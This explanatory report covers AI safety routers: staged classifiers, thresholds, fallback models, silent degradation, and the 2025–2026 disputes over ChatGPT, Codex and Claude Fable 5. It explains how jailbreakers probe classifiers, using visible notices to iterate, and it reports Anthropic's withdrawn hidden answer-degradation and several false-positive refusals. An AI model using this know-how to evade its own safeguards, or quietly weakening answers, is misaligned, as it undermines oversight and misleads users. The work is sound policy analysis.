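# Should AI providers publish how their safety routers work?

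## What a safety router does and what could be published about it

A safety router is the part of an AI service that decides, on safety grounds, which model answers a request or which restrictions apply to it. OpenAI began testing one in ChatGPT in September 2025, and Anthropic runs one in front of its most capable Claude models. A user may pick one model and get an answer from another because the router scored the request as dangerous or detected signs that the user was in distress.

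The routing logic is everything that determines the router's decision: the topics it covers, the classifiers that score requests, the thresholds that turn scores into decisions, signals about the user's account, and the models that receive the requests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of this and withhold the rest, partly because they expect attackers to use the details. Users objected to ChatGPT's routing in September 2025 and to a hidden safeguard in Claude in June 2026, and each time the company responded by explaining more.

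### The path of one request

Suppose a network administrator asks an AI service whether a flaw in the company's mail server is dangerous, and attaches a log file. Along with the question and the log, the model receives the earlier turns of the conversation, whatever the service remembers about the user, and the results of any web search. The safety checks cover all of this. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for the Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, the checks run on every request and include memory, connected apps, search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch to another model. If the log holds traces of an attack, a harmless question may score badly. OpenAI also checks more than the user's messages. For GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, its biology safeguards also scan calls to external tools and the final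 answer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that its classifiers assess images and audio.

A classifier is a separate AI system that scores a request or a reply for one kind of risk. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that scores a reply while the main model is still writing it. After each token (a word or a piece of one), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, given the text so far. The service can't take back text the user has already seen, so it stops the reply the first time this estimate exceeds a set threshold. Because one high score is enough, a long harmless reply has more chances of being stopped by mistake than a short one.

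*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system from the same company. The researchers trained its classifier on scores averaged over several consecutive tokens, so that a whole reply would not be flagged because of one odd token. They also had the classifier judge each reply together with the request that prompted it, since some replies look harmless on their own.

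Running a large classifier on all traffic is expensive, so providers use classifiers in stages. In the design of Cunningham and colleagues, a cheap first stage screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. In one tested version, about a tenth of the traffic went on to the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-5 biology safeguard also has two tiers. A fast classifier determines only whether the conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, places the reply in a taxonomy of biological threats, and the category determines whether the user may see it. Because that system uses a category instead of a score, "threshold" is a slight simplification for it.

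After a flag, the service can still answer, fall back, or block. Fallback means answering a flagged request with another, usually less capable, model. The choice depends on the topic and the model. If the administrator then asks for a working exploit to test the mail server, the service may send the request from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, whereas it sends flagged virology or toxicology questions from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. Opus 5 has no fallback for biology. On both Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, the service blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, in June 2026, it sent such attempts to Opus 4.8 instead of blocking them.

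Treatment can also depend on the account, so two people who send the same words can get different results. Anthropic lets organisations that do legitimate security or life-sciences work apply for looser restrictions, and it mentions "a range of account trust signals" that it does not list. As of October 2025, OpenAI was building a system to estimate whether a user is under 18 and direct those users to a more protected version of ChatGPT. The system would also use that version by default when the estimate was uncertain.

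In the Claude apps, the administrator then sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. An event notice is a message like this, or a data field that does the same job, that tells the user the router acted on a particular request. The conversation stays on the less capable model until the user changes back, which may trigger the same fallback again because the flagged text is still in the conversation. A user can also turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses at the flag. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's router, it instead switched models message by message and only temporarily. ChatGPT would tell the user which model was active "when asked", according to a statement by Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, that Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog. A user who did not ask could therefore miss the switch.

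### Where to set the threshold

Here are eight requests with invented scores from an imaginary cybersecurity classifier.

| Request | Actual purpose | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Student asks what a firewall does | Harmless | 0.05 |
| Developer wants a review of their own login code | Harmless | 0.20 |
| Intruder presents an attack as coursework | Misuse | 0.45 |
| Novelist asks how ransomware gangs negotiate | Harmless | 0.55 |
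| Intruder asks about one small step of an attack | Misuse | 0.65 |
| Hired tester wants an exploit for a client's server | Harmless | 0.75 |
| Intruder wants an exploit for a stranger's server | Misuse | 0.85 |
| Intruder asks openly for malware | Misuse | 0.95 |

With the threshold at 0.80, the classifier flags only the last two requests, so it catches two of the four intruders and flags no innocent users. At 0.60 it catches three intruders but also flags the hired tester, whose request is a false positive, meaning a harmless request that the classifier flags. At 0.40 it catches all four intruders but flags both the tester and the novelist. No threshold sorts all eight requests correctly, because the tester and the intruder want nearly the same thing and are hard to tell apart from their words alone. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, while a better classifier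 would widen the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests.

Engineers describe this tradeoff with two fractions. Recall is the share of misuse that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. In the table, recall rises from 50% to 75% to 100% as the threshold drops, while precision falls from 100% to 75% to 67%. OpenAI reported recall of 0.838 and precision of 0.647 for its biology monitor, so the monitor missed about one dangerous exchange in six, and about a third of its flags were wrong. Those figures come from a test set that OpenAI deliberately made hard with past jailbreaks and borderline cases, so they are weak evidence of how the monitor performs on ordinary traffic. OpenAI said it had favored recall over precision. Anthropic made a similar choice for Fable 5, putting robustness and coverage first to launch sooner.

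The table overstates precision because half of its requests are misuse, whereas real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless. If 100 of a million requests are misuse, a classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one harmless request in a thousand produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision is around 8%, even though it is a rather good classifier. (These numbers are also invented.) This is why developers tend to decide first how many false flags they will accept, then set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their test systems to flag 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well each system withstood attack. When they ran their final system on live Claude traffic without letting it act, it flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues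 had reported for the earlier system.

A false positive does less harm when the router falls back to another model instead of refusing. Anthropic argued at the launch of Fable 5 that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. A provider that believes this can justify flagging more requests, and Anthropic did so. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The administrator with the mail server may well consider the switch a greater loss than Anthropic does. This breadth comes from how the provider defines the topic, so a user who knew the exact threshold would still not know why a routine chemistry question had gone to another model.

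Attackers try to change these scores. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, typically by presenting the request in a form that the safeguards do not recognise. Some jailbreaks work for only one task, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. Sharma and colleagues set the threshold at the vast majority of queries in a domain. They worry most about universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise needs reliable help with many steps in a row.

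Probing means sending many requests and using the responses to find a safeguard's limits. OpenAI uses the word more loosely in its GPT-5 system card, for persistent attempts to get dangerous biological content, whether or not the person is trying to find those limits. Anthropic used the narrower sense in June 2026, when it said that "visible safeguards can be probed" and so take longer to get right (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

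### Routing for safety and routing for cost

Most discussion of "routers" in AI is about cost and speed rather than safety. A provider with several models sends easy questions to a cheap, fast one and hard questions to an expensive, slow one. OpenAI built GPT-5 this way. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described it as a network of models, some weaker and cheaper and others stronger and more expensive. It reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that many of them resented the loss of control. The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as a request to think hard. OpenAI kept training it on signals that included how often users switched models by hand. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over.

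Within a month, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a second use for the same router. It would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI considered that model better suited to these conversations, so the switch is the reverse of what happens to a flagged cybersecurity request in Claude. By October 2025, OpenAI was sending many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, in order to respond faster.

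The two jobs then proved hard to separate. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers on its $5 plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who blamed slow reasoning models for a drop in daily users, and itself points to the expense. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the router raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. The reported reasons were commercial, but removing the router also ended the forwarding of distressed users. OpenAI responded that the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks.

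This difference matters a lot for disclosure. The fear that attackers will exploit the details is a reason to withhold a threshold for bioweapons questions, but hardly a reason to withhold the rule that sends a customer to a smaller model after a usage limit. When one router does both jobs, a provider that keeps all of it secret on security grounds also hides how it saves money, and a user who gets a thin answer cannot tell which rule produced it. Providers can keep the two jobs separate. In Claude's programming interface (API), which developers use to build on the model, only a safety classifier's decision triggers a fallback; the API reports an overloaded server or an exceeded rate limit to the developer as such, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

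### Weakening an answer without switching models

Silent degradation is deliberately weakening an answer without telling the user. It belongs in this subject even though it can happen without a second model and a narrow definition of "router" would exclude it, as the original safety documentation for Claude Fable 5 shows. Anthropic wrote there, as quoted by Willison (2026), that its safeguards against requests that would help to develop rival frontier models would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The listed methods were changing the prompt that the model receives, adding a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a small number of parameters to adjust the model's behaviour. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.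 It dropped the hidden part within days, after researchers protested.

A silently degraded request follows the same path as the administrator's request until the last step. A safeguard picks it out by topic, and the service treats it differently on safety grounds. A rule requiring providers to name the model that answered would expose every fallback but not silent degradation, because Fable 5 would still have answered, though with less than its full ability. The router's intervention is therefore worth disclosing, along with the model's name.

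### Six levels of disclosure

"Publish the routing logic" can mean anything from adding a sentence to a help page to releasing a file that lets anyone run the classifier. The table sorts the possibilities into six disclosure levels. The ordering is specific to this report, not an industry standard. The examples are invented, except that the data field at the third level is based on one in Claude's API.

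| Disclosure level | What it tells people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A safety router operates | "For safety reasons, a different model may answer some messages." |
| Topics | Which subjects it covers | "Requests for penetration testing may go to a less capable model." |
| Event notices | It acted on this request | `"category": "cyber"` |
| Error rates | How often it is wrong | "Last month our biology classifier flagged 3 in 1,000 harmless biology questions." |
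| Architecture | How the parts fit together | "A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one." |
| Exact thresholds and weights | The numbers themselves | `"bio_threshold": 0.62`, with the classifier's trained parameters |

Outsiders do not always have even the first level of information. William Falcon, who heads the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4 had already used a routing system. At the second level, Anthropic's help pages name topics in some detail, and Anthropic gives 6 August 2026 as the date of a change to the biology classifier for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Dates matter because providers keep adjusting their systems, so a list of topics can become outdated.

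Error rates need more care than the other levels because several published figures look like error rates but aren't. "Fewer than 5% of sessions" is a trigger rate, which counts correct and false flags together. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured is also a trigger rate, but the two can't be compared because the first counts sessions across all of Fable 5's new safeguards, while the second counts traffic flagged by a system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A user who wants to know the chance that an honest question will be wrongly flagged needs a false-positive rate for that topic. OpenAI's precision and recall figures are real error rates, though for deliberately difficult test material.

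Companies have been surprisingly open at the level of architecture, but this is also where they begin to withhold details. OpenAI published the two-tier design described above but withheld a fuller internal report, saying it contained information "potentially useful to attackers". Sharma and colleagues left out certain details of their method "to preserve system security". Account signals also belong at this level, and Anthropic has said publicly only that it uses some. Destination models belong to more than one level. Claude's API identifies the model that served each request, but Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model there, so developers have to infer it from individual requests.

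The sixth level differs in kind from the fifth because someone who has a classifier's weights, the numbers set by training, can run it privately and test any wording against it without sending the provider a request. A description of the architecture does not allow this. Even a published calibration target, such as the 0.1% of WildChat exchanges, does not reveal the threshold to a reader who lacks the classifier.

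A provider doesn't have to disclose the levels in order. Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard, and published its topic, expected share of traffic and general methods. It left out the event notice, the only item that would have helped a person whose answer had just got worse. A provider can also share details confidentially with auditors, vetted researchers or governments. For example, it might list its topics on a help page but show its thresholds only to a government institute.

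## The disputes over routing in ChatGPT and Claude, 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and June 2026, users of three AI products learned that a safeguard could change their answers without notifying them when it did. OpenAI's safety router was moving ChatGPT messages to another model, and Codex, its programming assistant, was doing the same to some developers. Anthropic chose to hide a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 from the people it affected. None of these safeguards was a complete secret. OpenAI had announced the ChatGPT router weeks before the complaints began, and Anthropic described its hidden safeguard in a public document the day it released the model. The disputes are therefore evidence about a fairly specific situation, in which users can find out that a safeguard exists but cannot tell when it has affected them.

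### ChatGPT's router, September 2025

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. It was under pressure from lawsuits in the United States, which claimed that ChatGPT had assisted a teenager's suicide, among other things by offering help with the note, according to heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*. Windows Report's *ChatGPT to Route Sensitive Conversations to Reasoning Models* said OpenAI chose reasoning models because it had trained them to apply its safety rules more carefully. LLMBase, a news aggregator, named GPT-5-thinking and o3 as examples of these models.

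A user who followed this news knew that a router was coming, which topic it would cover and roughly where flagged messages would go, but not how severe distress had to be to count as "acute" or how to recognise a switch.

On 27 September a post on X reported that ChatGPT was sending some messages to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented. The evidence was telemetry, the technical data that the service records along with a reply. One field named the model that had answered, and another recorded an automatic switch. The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model* reported that other users then got similar results. They also found what looked like a second destination, gpt-5-a-t-mini, for prompts that might be asking for something illegal, although OpenAI had announced routing for only one other topic.

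Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day. In the statement that Willison reproduced, he confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. Most people who talk about their grief or a new love are in no danger. Turley also widened the list of models the router could switch to, which now included "a reasoning model or GPT-5 designed to handle these contexts with extra care". That would cover a model like gpt-5-chat-safety, though he did not name it. Even after his reply, heise could not say how sensitive a topic had to be before the model changed.

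Subscribers complained about a lack of notice and a lack of control. Nield writes in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that it was not particularly clear when the switches happened. Users also had no way to turn the routing off, and one of them called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". A label on each rerouted reply would have settled the complaint about notice but not the one about control. Some critics also found the routing patronising and objected that it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

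Part of the anger had little to do with disclosure. Many users were attached to GPT-4o, an older, warmer model, and had already complained that GPT-5 was cold. The Decoder traced this attachment to OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT more human. Turley began his statement by acknowledging "strong reactions to 4o responses". A notice would have told users who wanted GPT-4o's company that it had been replaced, but it would not have made up for the loss.

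### What Lex tested

The fullest outside analysis appeared on 28 September, one day after the discovery. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges between ChatGPT and a tester who had given the model a persona called Nexus. Lex used the language model DeepSeek V3.1 to parse the data, picked out the exchanges gpt-5-chat-safety had answered, and sorted their prompts by intent.

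Several of these prompts look harmless. In one, the tester told Nexus that something was "a welcome one", and in another asked how Nexus's views differed from those of the underlying language model. Of two nearly identical instructions, "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex concluded that any prompt with emotional or persona-based context triggered the router, and called the evidence irrefutable.

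Some of this evidence is solid. The telemetry shows which model answered, OpenAI confirmed the routing within a day, and the quoted prompts don't read as signs of acute distress. A handful of such cases is enough to show that the router was switching models in conversations outside the topic OpenAI had announced.

The evidence for the claim about "any" emotional prompt is weaker. Lex classified the prompts that had triggered a switch, so the sample cannot show how many emotional prompts did not trigger one. All the exchanges came from one tester with an unusual style of conversation. There was only one matched pair, and its two prompts differed in both the praise and the name, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The prompts also came at different points in a conversation. If the classifier also read earlier messages, something the tester had written before the second prompt may have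 caused the switch to the safety model. A stronger test would send each version many times in fresh conversations and vary the praise and the name separately. Lex published the raw data, so others can check the classification.

Lex's explanations of why the router acted are guesses. Lex suggested, for instance, that OpenAI wanted a more constrained model to answer questions about the chatbot's identity, and that it was using the router to police personal attachment to the chatbot. That may be right, and a company facing lawsuits over vulnerable users might do this deliberately. If so, OpenAI may have wanted the router to catch prompts that Lex considers harmless affection. The telemetry can't settle this because it records that a switch occurred but not the rule behind it.

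The phrase "previously undisclosed" in Lex's title is only partly right. As Lex acknowledged, OpenAI had disclosed that it would build such a router, but not the model's name or the real breadth of the topic. Lex argued that this mismatch could support a claim of deceptive trade practice under Australian consumer law, since subscribers had chosen one product and received another. This is a pseudonymous analyst's legal theory, but the underlying factual complaint is sound, because a published topic list misleads users if the router covers much more than the list.

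### How ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations now

OpenAI soon began to rely less on switching models. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress and respond to it better, working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. Routing continued, but the destination now depended on which model the user had chosen. Routed conversations went to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without extended reasoning, according to OpenAI (2025).

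In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers on its cheapest plan but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers, even though paying customers had led the protests in September. OpenAI said feedback showed that free and low-cost users preferred the ordinary chat experience, according to a WIRED report relayed by The Decoder. The company said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology had improved. It did not present the removal as a response to complaints about secrecy.

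In 2026 OpenAI described further work on the default model, by then GPT-5.5 Instant, and on "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT recognise context in sensitive conversations. In OpenAI's own tests, which simulated high-risk cases across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Because the simulated cases were high-risk, the tests do not measure how often ChatGPT treats a harmless conversation as a crisis.

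It is uncertain whether ChatGPT still moves distressed Plus or Pro subscribers to a different model. The publications about the default model do not settle the question, and the router's status was last documented in December 2025. If OpenAI has stopped switching models, users can no longer learn much from the model's name, because a safety summary could change the tone and content of a reply without changing the label on the conversation.

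### Codex, February 2026

A similar dispute arose over cybersecurity requests in Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for grading dangerous capabilities. The grade required extra safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking.

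According to the Hacker News thread *Ask HN* (2026), a Pro subscriber noticed on 12 February 2026 that Codex had become slower during the day and had a "very different feeling". The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had written the replies. The rerouting later returned even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to prevent it. By then the user could quickly recognise it from the quality of the work.

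When OpenAI wrote its help page, only the newest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message when rerouting occurred, and OpenAI expected to add the message to its other programs within days. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quoted this plan while accusing the company of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that locked people out. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

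OpenAI applied many of the checks to whole accounts, so a developer flagged by mistake could lose GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary programming too, and had to join a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to get it back. OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases, and that it expected the safeguards to affect a very small portion of traffic. The public complaints can't show whether that expectation was right, because they come from a few forum threads, where annoyed users are the most likely to post.

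This looks more like a poorly timed release than an attempt to hide the rerouting. GPT-5.2 appeared by name in the logs and on OpenAI's help page, and the company was preparing notices. But developers paying for a particular model had to check a log file to learn that a different one was responding, and OpenAI could have delayed the rerouting until every program displayed the notice. By the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide on a personal blog, was telling developers to check the model field in Codex's output and report mistakes through its feedback command.

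OpenAI had withdrawn both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers by early June, according to a thread on its developer forum in which KenkoGeek (2026) asked the company to bring back GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI documents refusals, errors and access limits for its more recent models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as of late November 2026, developers who use the API receive an error with the code `cyber_policy` when the safeguards act. OpenAI may also limit access to the model while it reviews the activity, and customers can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. If a business has not given each end user a separate identifier, the limit may apply to the whole organisation. OpenAI does not state how much suspicious activity triggers a limit, and it notes that Codex has different safeguards from the API. Developers who receive the error still get clear notice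 that the safeguards have acted, which the Pro subscriber in February did not.

How a model handles a request also depends on who sends it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra might therefore refuse legitimate security work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one evaluation, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Notebookcheck, the requests were jailbreak attempts, and the runs did not include the protections of normal operation. A security professional therefore cannot use the 91.5% figure to estimate how often Astra will refuse an honest request.

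### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model for vetted partners with some safeguards removed. In its launch post, Anthropic listed three subjects on which Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead of Fable 5: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. It promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". By default, the API would block such requests and give developers the category of refusal, but developers could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

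Anthropic disclosed a fourth safeguard on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the safety documentation that accompanies a model, but not in the launch post. For requests about frontier model development, meaning work on the most capable AI models, Anthropic used silent degradation instead of fallback. Examples of such work included pipelines for a model's initial training, infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips.

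Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting the subject. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and it feared speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe the second risk was.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original wording in Willison. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. AI developers are probably much heavier users than average, which would lower that share. Even so, a rate this low across the whole service could have been a serious problem for a laboratory that relied on Fable 5 every day.

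The hidden design was deliberate, and Anthropic had worked on it for some time. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with signs of what it calls apparent distress. It tracked those signs and found no increase in the launched version compared with the model without the safeguard. This welfare check does not measure how much worse the answers became, which a customer would have wanted to know.

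Researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called it "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and at least one former employee. Some objected mainly to the secrecy, while others objected that Anthropic would restrict rivals' research while using its own best model for the same purpose. A notice does not address that second objection.

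Some prominent users did not join in. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, praised the model's performance. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the release exciting but its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic reversed the policy late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. A longer statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), said that Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because users can probe visible ones, and promised that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The change would begin "this week", so the hidden version may have kept running briefly after the apology. Later in June, Anthropic temporarily suspended all access to Fable 5.

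The company kept the restriction itself. A developer who asks for help with a frontier training run still does not get Fable 5's best answer, but now knows this and can take the work elsewhere. Willison welcomed the visibility but thought it would be "a whole lot better" to drop this category of refusals entirely. The research organisation Forethought drew a broader lesson from the episode in *Notes on Inference Integrity*. A company can publish a detailed account of how it trains a model to behave and then alter that behaviour when the model runs, so Forethought calls on companies to take guarantees about running models as seriously as those accounts.

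### What the changelog preserved

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and added a changelog. According to the changelog, an earlier version had described the initial safeguards, and Anthropic had since changed both the safeguards and the description. In smaller edits, also listed there, Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard and deleted the word "further" from a passage on limited deployments because this safeguard was no longer different in nature from the others.

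A changelog is better than a silent edit, but this one does not reproduce the text it replaced. The passage that contained "not visible to the user" and the 0.03% estimate now describes a visible fallback. The old design survives only in the discussion of the model's welfare, where Anthropic refers to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Customers who used Fable 5 in its first days and want to know what might have happened to their answers have to rely on copies like Willison's. That is a real gap in a document meant to record how a company made a model safe, and an archived copy of the first version would close it.

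### Two mistakes in accounts of the episode

Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology fallbacks were visible by design from the first day, and Anthropic announced them in its launch post. Some press accounts have still treated all of Fable 5's safeguards as hidden, but Goldman distinguished the open redirection of cybersecurity and biology requests from the covert weakening of answers about AI development.

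The hidden safeguard applied to frontier model development, so it is also a mistake to describe it as a defence against distillation. The two are easy to confuse because both concern competitors. A company that sends Fable 5 a hundred thousand questions and trains its own model on the replies is practising distillation. From the launch onwards, flagged requests of this kind fell back visibly to Opus 4.8. A company that asks Fable 5 to fix the software that coordinates its training run is doing frontier model development, and it could have received a weakened answer without knowing it. Such a company may have no interest in copying Claude, which is partly why researchers with no connection to distillation felt that the policy was aimed at them.

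### False positives at launch

The visible safeguards also caused problems. The day after the launch, the Understanding AI writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question received a normal answer.

This false positive on a question about protein was predictable, since Anthropic was sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, had told Goldman before the reversal that the safeguards would initially block some benign requests.

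Making the fourth safeguard visible would probably cause more of these errors. Anthropic had argued that a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives. After the reversal, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Outsiders could not have checked the claim about the hidden version. A journalist could catch the error about protein because the screen showed a switch, but a chip designer who got a mediocre answer from Fable 5 would have had no reason to report a false positive.

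### The cases by disclosure level

| Case | What the provider published | What users lacked when they complained | What the provider then offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Existence; "acute distress" as the topic | Event notices; an accurate topic | A wider description of the topic; the model's name on request |
| Codex, February 2026 | Existence; cybersecurity as the topic; GPT-5.2 as the destination | Event notices in most programs | Notices, added in stages |
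| Fable 5, visible safeguards | Existence; topics; event notices; an overall trigger rate | Error rates by topic | A promise to reduce false positives |
| Fable 5, hidden safeguard | Existence; topic; estimated share of traffic; general methods | Event notices | Visible fallback, with a stated reason in the API |

Anthropic's hidden safeguard compares well with ChatGPT's router in the amount of published detail, and the topic OpenAI announced for its router turned out to be too narrow. But Anthropic's critics had the stronger complaint, because Anthropic designed its safeguard so that affected users would not find out. OpenAI's router left a model name in the telemetry, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

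ChatGPT and Codex users discovered the safeguards themselves, by noticing a change and finding the second model's name in technical data. Fable 5's users had no second model to find, and they learned of the safeguard because Anthropic wrote about it. The outcry of 9 and 10 June would probably not have happened then if Anthropic had left one paragraph out of a 319-page document, so a cynical provider could conclude that it should disclose less.

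Providers quickly changed how they notified users about routing in response to the complaints, but they did much less to disclose error rates. Neither Turley's reply nor Anthropic's apology included a false-positive rate, so ChatGPT subscribers and AI researchers who now knew what the safeguard covered still could not tell how often it would misjudge an ordinary request.

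## The case for withholding routing details

The security argument for secrecy is that people find jailbreaks mostly by trial and error, and details about the router let them skip some of the failures. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack needs a wording that scores below the classifier's threshold but that the model still understands well enough to answer properly. Most attempts fail. An attacker who already knows which topics the classifier covers doesn't have to use attempts to find out.

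If the service also shows a notice when a request falls back to a weaker model, an attacker knows at once that the wording failed and can try another. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the answer itself, which takes longer and may require expertise the attacker doesn't have.

These risks matter largely because a provider can't repair a weakness the moment someone finds it. The provider has to notice the attack, work out why it succeeded, retrain the classifier and check that the new version doesn't flag too many harmless requests. Anthropic expected Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promised quick updates if a universal jailbreak became public. In the launch post, it conceded that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and said it aimed to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow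 and costly" that it could stop them before anyone used them at scale.

On this view the provider is in a race, and disclosure gives the other side a head start. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 attempts a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the provider updates its classifier every five days, which forces the attacker to start again. The attacker has a 39% chance of getting through before the next update. If published details raise the chance per attempt to 1 in 1,000, that figure rises to more than 99%. (I.e. almost every update would come too late. The numbers are invented.)

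Some evidence for the head start comes from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws that became fully public with attacks on flaws that went through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made a first attack more likely and made attacks spread faster and to more of the target population. The total volume of attacks did not change, but attacks came earlier, when fewer defenders are likely to have installed a fix. The effect was larger when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because attackers pick the times when security staff are busiest.

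This supports the argument about timing, but publishing routing details would probably do less damage than publishing software flaws. A software flaw gives attackers a way into a system, while a list of topics only tells them what the router checks for. Software makers also have to wait for customers to install a patch, while an AI provider can protect everyone at once by replacing a classifier on its own servers.

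### What OpenAI and Anthropic have given as reasons

OpenAI withheld its fuller report on GPT-5's biology safeguards because attackers might use it, and Anthropic's researchers left out some details of their classifiers for similar reasons. OpenAI also chose not to describe all of GPT-5's defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. The company cited the "adversarial nature" of these attacks.

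These statements are about particular defences against people who want to cause harm. Applying them to ChatGPT's router for emotional conversations is a rather weak inference. The person most likely to evade that router is a user who wants to keep talking to a favourite model, or someone in distress who doesn't want a more careful answer. A provider might still worry about helping these users avoid a safeguard, but that is different from worrying about helping criminals.

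Anthropic has made the most explicit case for hiding a router's reaction, in its statement about Fable 5, which appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company argued that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

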